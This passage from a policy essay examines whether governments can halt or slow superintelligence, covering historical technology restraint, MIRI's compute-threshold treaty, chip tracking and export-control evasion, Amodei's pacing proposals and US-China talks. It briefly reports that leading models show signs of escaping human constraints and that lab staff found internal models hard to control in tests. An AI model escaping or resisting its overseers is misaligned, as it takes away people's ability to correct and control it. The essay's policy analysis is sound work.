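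The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of its deputy heads, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their abandoned sites in 1991. Neither side could reliably check on the other, so the conditions for stable restraint were missing. Yet the United States did not rebuild its own arsenal, and nearly two decades of cheating brought the Soviet Union no advantage it could use.

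Nuclear power offered large commercial gains. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries that resisted it gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. None of them cheated by building reactors in secret, because a power station can't be hidden. Refusing nuclear power was expensive for Italy, but it didn't give a rival power over the country, because Italy can buy electricity from France, which generates about two thirds of its own from nuclear reactors.

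Scientists are trying to stop mirror life before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. They might escape the immune systems and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Some of the 38 scientists who asked the world not to create them had been working towards doing so. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without them. Few people have money or careers at stake, so giving up mirror bacteria is easy for now.

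Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they gave their builders the kind of power Vinge had in mind. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. International inspectors, the threat of sanctions and American protection for allies all helped. But North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, and the great powers have kept their arsenals. States have limited how many countries have nuclear weapons, but they didn't stop the first ones from being built.

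### How strong was the temptation?

AI Impacts studied why people resist valuable technologies, using nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials as cases. Geoengineering includes spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

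AI Impacts attributes this restraint mainly to social norms, especially when regulators can enforce them. Regulators also have a reason to refuse, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

Restraint can reinforce itself, too. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until around 1970, when regulation and protests began to slow construction and companies stopped learning from new plants. Opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that might show this. A banned technology can therefore fall behind its competitors, although progress elsewhere may make it easier to build, as Bostrom's conjecture suggests.

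These cases show that societies can forgo enormous benefits, but they are weak evidence about a technology whose builder keeps most of the benefit. This is the main doubt about them, and AI Impacts raises it itself. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives without necessarily earning its maker much more money, and cheaper nuclear power would have benefited the public in ways that no single company could charge for. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

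The risks of AI may also differ from those of nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a partial ban removes part of the danger. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban that worked only as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people overestimate the economic forces behind technology. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections then killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also complains that people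 treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

Her most interesting argument is that restraint may not require any sacrifice. The whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anybody would gain from eating it. If a superintelligent machine would probably destroy the people who built it, they have no more reason to build it than to eat sand. In the second payoff table, this means raising the chance of catastrophe until building is no longer the better choice. But the argument works only if the people in charge believe in the danger. Grace acknowledges that they might misjudge it, or care more about a chance at scientific success than about a disaster some years away.

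### Racing because others might

When restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, a government that is certain its rival will build has good reason to build too. The rival sees this and does the same, so both predictions come true. Fisher and Severini make this argument about human-level AI. If it becomes inevitable, they write, that will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They think that admitting how uncertain the forecasts are would give governments and companies more room to choose. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who make the same point about technology in general. Even if technology doesn't drive history, they argue, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

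The first atomic bomb is a good example. The Allies started building it because they feared that Germany would get there first, but Germany had no full-scale bomb project after 1942. In his Wired essay, Joy stresses how naturally the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Some physicists thought it should stop. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, argued for continuing because the United Nations, about to be founded, ought to know that such weapons were possible. Joy thinks the work more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. A year later the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

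Changing what leaders expect their rivals to do isn't always enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so leaders who expect a safe and decisive advantage will go ahead even if they think everyone else will hold back. To stop, they would have to decide that the technology is more dangerous or less valuable than they thought. Leaders may also be right that a rival is building, as they would have been about Soviet biological weapons.

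### Futures without a singularity

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he described several futures without one. They begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers never learn to make good use of ever more powerful computers. Large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop buying better hardware, so manufacturers stop improving it, even though they have not reached a physical limit. By 2040, the singularity still has not happened.

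In "A Return to MADness", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, the great powers again keep arsenals that could end civilization in an afternoon, perhaps without anyone deciding to start a war. In "The Golden Age", the population declines gently and everyone has a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", people rebuild civilization after repeated disasters. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth as the best protection.

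The early signs of an Age of Failed Dreams have not appeared. Demand for AI chips has soared, and AI now writes much of the software that Vinge feared nobody could write. Progress could still stall at a higher level, or a nuclear war could stop it.

In all of these futures, people fail to build superhuman machines because they lack the skill or lose the means in a disaster, not because they decide against it. Vinge left out the kind of refusal that has so far prevented human cloning, presumably because he didn't believe it could last against competition. Yet he saw some advantages in slower progress. People might notice important insights they had missed in their hurry, and in a Golden Age they could try out changes, such as much longer lives, gently and over many centuries. Even then, he expected humanity to become something greater eventually, perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years from now.

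## Could governments stop or slow the development of superintelligence now?

The United States and China could probably stop companies from training much larger AI models for several years, because such training needs huge numbers of chips that only a few firms can make. Both governments would have to want this, and as of early December 2026 neither does. They have begun to talk about AI safety but have agreed to no limits on development. A ban would get harder to enforce each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

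### Ban, pause, speed limit or safer route

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on building it. According to the institute's newsletter, the signatories want the ban "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures. Such different people could agree partly because the statement is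 so short. It doesn't define superintelligence by anything an inspector could measure or specify who would enforce the ban.

A pause would cover more, because it would also stop work on models well short of superintelligence until developers met certain conditions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted a treaty for one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that the pause might have to last decades. They suggest lifting it only after years of success in solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks fail, he would have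 the United States resume research as slowly as it can without losing to China.

A speed limit would let development continue at a slower pace. Ord lists several possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including monitoring, rules that keep people in meaningful control, a cap on monthly capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain methods. He worries that AI that speeds up AI research would create dangers faster than safety researchers and society could respond to them. A single system with bad goals could also corrupt all its successors.

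Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants to limit the speed of AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with China.

The fourth approach is to develop safer technologies first. Nick Bostrom has argued for this since 2002 under the name "differential technological development". Governments could, for example, pay for better computer security before AI systems can hack expertly, or favour AI that does one job, such as medical diagnosis, over AI that can do everything. Few people object to this, but it protects people only if the defence arrives before the dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues doubt that it will, because some attacks, perhaps including biological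 ones, may remain far cheaper than protection against them.

### Where the treaty draws the line

Nobody can measure directly how dangerous a model will be, so MIRI's proposed treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations developers can use to train it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would monitor any training above 10²² operations. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model above 10²³. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10²⁵, so the treaty would ban training new models with even that many operations. People could keep using the models they already have.

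The treaty would also require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. The table gives rough training times for a group of that size and for a large data centre, assuming the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed.

| Operations in training | Under the treaty | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
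|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | monitoring begins | 7 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | ban begins | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | illegal | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | illegal | 200 years | 12 days |

Someone who hid 16 chips could do little harm with them at first. But the operator of a large data centre could break the treaty in an afternoon, so inspectors would need to know at all times what its chips were doing.

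### Chips, buildings and inspectors

Governments could control chips more easily than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and shipping one of its machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register every new chip and track it after it leaves.

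Finding the chips that companies have already bought would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies combine sales records, reports from owners, tips from whistleblowers and data on electricity use. An illegal project on the scale of today's leading models would be hard to hide, since 100,000 H100s use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. But the owner could admit to having the chips and pretend to use them for something else, such as answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the machines, and any site whose work they couldn't verify would have to close.

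The treaty would give the United States and China most of the power. Inspectors from both would have to approve each monitored training run, and any member could demand an inspection at short notice. A country accused of cheating would have five days to answer. Penalties could include sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. But the council that runs the treaty would have to decide unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a ruling against itself. If one of them cheated, the other would have to rely on its own spies and threats.

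Mint describes a simpler scheme, a "hardwired pause", in which factories would make only chips that run approved models and can't train new ones. Some of these chips would have a particular model built into their circuits. As owners replaced their old chips, the world would gradually lose the ability to train large models, while people kept the benefits of existing AI. Its proposers think such a pause could last a decade or more, but that depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

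### Getting around the controls

American export controls are a partial test of whether governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. That is about one and a half times the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. A treaty would have better chances than these controls, because the Chinese government would be helping to find the chips instead of welcoming them. But inspectors would start out not knowing where a large number of chips were.

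In June, Anthropic made a similar point when it called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development. According to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), the company compared the problem to nuclear arms control but considered it harder because training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

More efficient algorithms are a bigger problem in the long run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 10²² in a little over four years. The 16 hidden chips could then train it in about a week without inspectors watching. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

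For this reason the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues dislike the idea but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This plan was more convincing in 2025, when people did nearly all the research. AI agents now do part of it, and governments can't monitor them through interviews. Scher and colleagues warned that a pause would have to begin before AI could do much of its own development, because after that point inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

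Open-weight models make this harder still, because anyone can download the trained files and no government can recall all the copies. The best of these models are mostly Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. A cheater could improve one without paying for the original training. The lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training is meant to prevent this, but 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks.

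Governments have more power over models that companies offer to the public, and can evidently stop such a service quickly. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to switch the model off, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

### How slow is a speed limit?

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for American legislation that includes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. This would set a minimum for Ord's generation time, which determines whether growth can run away. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year. If each were twice as capable as the last, capability could rise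 at most 64-fold in that year. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations, or a 16-fold rise.

That still allows very fast growth, and companies could get around the rule with many small upgrades. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the proposal on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every improvement. He estimated it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. By that estimate, the waiting period alone would fall well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped in September to gain for safety research, though his proposal also includes other measures, such as letting the government block dangerous training.

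Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that continuing it would delay full automation by about two weeks. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the company's offer to slowing to 85. UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while dozens of engineers move to safety and security work. Because smaller experiments continue, Lifland thinks the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects his model somewhat underestimates the effect.

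Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments, because both run on chips. It would also spare officials from judging whether each new model was safe.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders instead propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety improves, and companies could pass capability thresholds only with adequate safeguards. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a single number that companies can calculate with little computation and that is lower the better a model predicts text. But training a model to solve problems after it has learned to predict text can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity.

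### Rivals, rebounds, power and lost cures

The most common objection to a treaty is that rivals won't sign it. Scher and colleagues accept that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The two countries have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026), so together they could put a lot of pressure on everyone else. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other if they agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes. I think this is right about inspections, but it doesn't settle what to do when they reveal cheating. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of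 catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

A pause could also end in a sudden jump in the computing power used to train models. If governments banned large training runs for three years but let chip production and research continue at recent rates, the chips sold each year would provide about 16 times as much computing power by the end of the ban, and algorithms would be 27 times as efficient. The first large model after the pause could then use roughly 400 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it, and people would have had no chance to learn from models in between. This is a strong argument against pausing only training, but a weaker one against MIRI's treaty, which also limits research, and against the hardwired pause, which limits the chips. Governments could also make the jump smaller by lifting a ban in steps.

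Whoever enforced a ban would gain a lot of power. Officials would track chips, watch data centres and question researchers, and a government could misuse these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think a race to superintelligence would be worse, because if it succeeded, it might leave between one and ten people in control of the technology. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely without a treaty, since otherwise the surveillance would be unnecessary.

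Delaying advanced AI could also mean that people die whom it would have saved. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would save ten million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean ten million more deaths, about 0.12 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. Scher and colleagues say many experts put that chance at 10 percent, which could easily justify even a decade's delay, but for someone who puts it at one in 10,000, even one year would be too long.

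A slowdown helps only if the extra time makes AI safer. Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thinks researchers can learn plenty from today's models. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks a slowdown in one country can't be enough.

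### Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, even though the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it. When Trump was asked the next day about a slowdown, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. His vice president, JD Vance, called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

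Both governments then took small steps. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. That month the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

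Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement would not slow the development of AI, because it concerns the use of AI in war.

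MIRI imagines governments reaching its proposed treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking their own chips. Next they would open channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs, and then they would negotiate limits. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but chip tracking, which is part of the first, has hardly begun.

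Chinese officials have started to describe the danger in stronger terms. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*. China's planning agency has also promised faster legislation and safety standards for AI. These statements don't commit China to slowing down, but a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reason to negotiate.

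Chinese companies had got around US export controls on chips by renting computing power abroad, especially in South-East Asia. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that in November the United States began to require a licence for large rentals of this kind. This may slow Chinese developers for a while, but it also pushes them towards chips made in China. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. As China depends less on TSMC and ASML, any future treaty will have to rely more on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

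American voters are more cautious than their president. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Politicians could probably support a slowdown without losing many votes, but people who think AI is developing too fast might still oppose a ban once they heard its drawbacks.

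### The argument inside the laboratories

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found them hard to control in tests. Some insiders think they can fix this, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

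OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Its leaders complain that they had to do so without knowing whether competitors were being as careful. Critics in the industry and the White House accuse Anthropic of using safety as a pretext to slow its rivals.

Outside evaluators could reassure both sides, and both companies have agreed to give them access. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei has promised to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, and Mowshowitz asks how he would find that out in time.

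Some staff want to keep future models inside the company instead of releasing them. That would protect the public from criminals misusing them, but the company could still use the models to build their successors. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.
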